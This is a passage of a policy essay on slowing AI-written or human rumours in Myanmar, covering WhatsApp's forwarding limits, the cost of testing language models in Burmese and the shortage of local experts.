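Platforms can slow a rumour without judging its content. In 2018, after rumours about child kidnappers on WhatsApp had led to lynchings in India, WhatsApp limited users there to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. In April 2020 it limited messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time, and said that the number of such messages then fell by 70 per cent. Facebook added a five-chat limit to Messenger later that year, three years after the chain messages in Myanmar. Nobody has shown that these limits prevented attacks, but they take effect at once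 and apply to every rumour, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

Different companies would pay for work on models and work on distribution, so the two compete less than one might expect. OpenAI can test a model in Burmese without taking reviewers away from Facebook. The test would also be inexpensive for a large developer. Paying sixty experts and writers $100 a day for ten days would cost $60,000. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models increases the computing those models need by about 20 per cent.

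Finding qualified people for these tests is harder than finding the money. A good test needs Burmese speakers who know how hatred spreads in Myanmar, and they are the same people who monitor posts and warn platforms. Since the 2021 coup, many of their organisations have closed and funding has declined. Human Rights Myanmar lacked the capacity to examine all three platforms in its first report, so it left the 380 posts from Telegram and TikTok for later.
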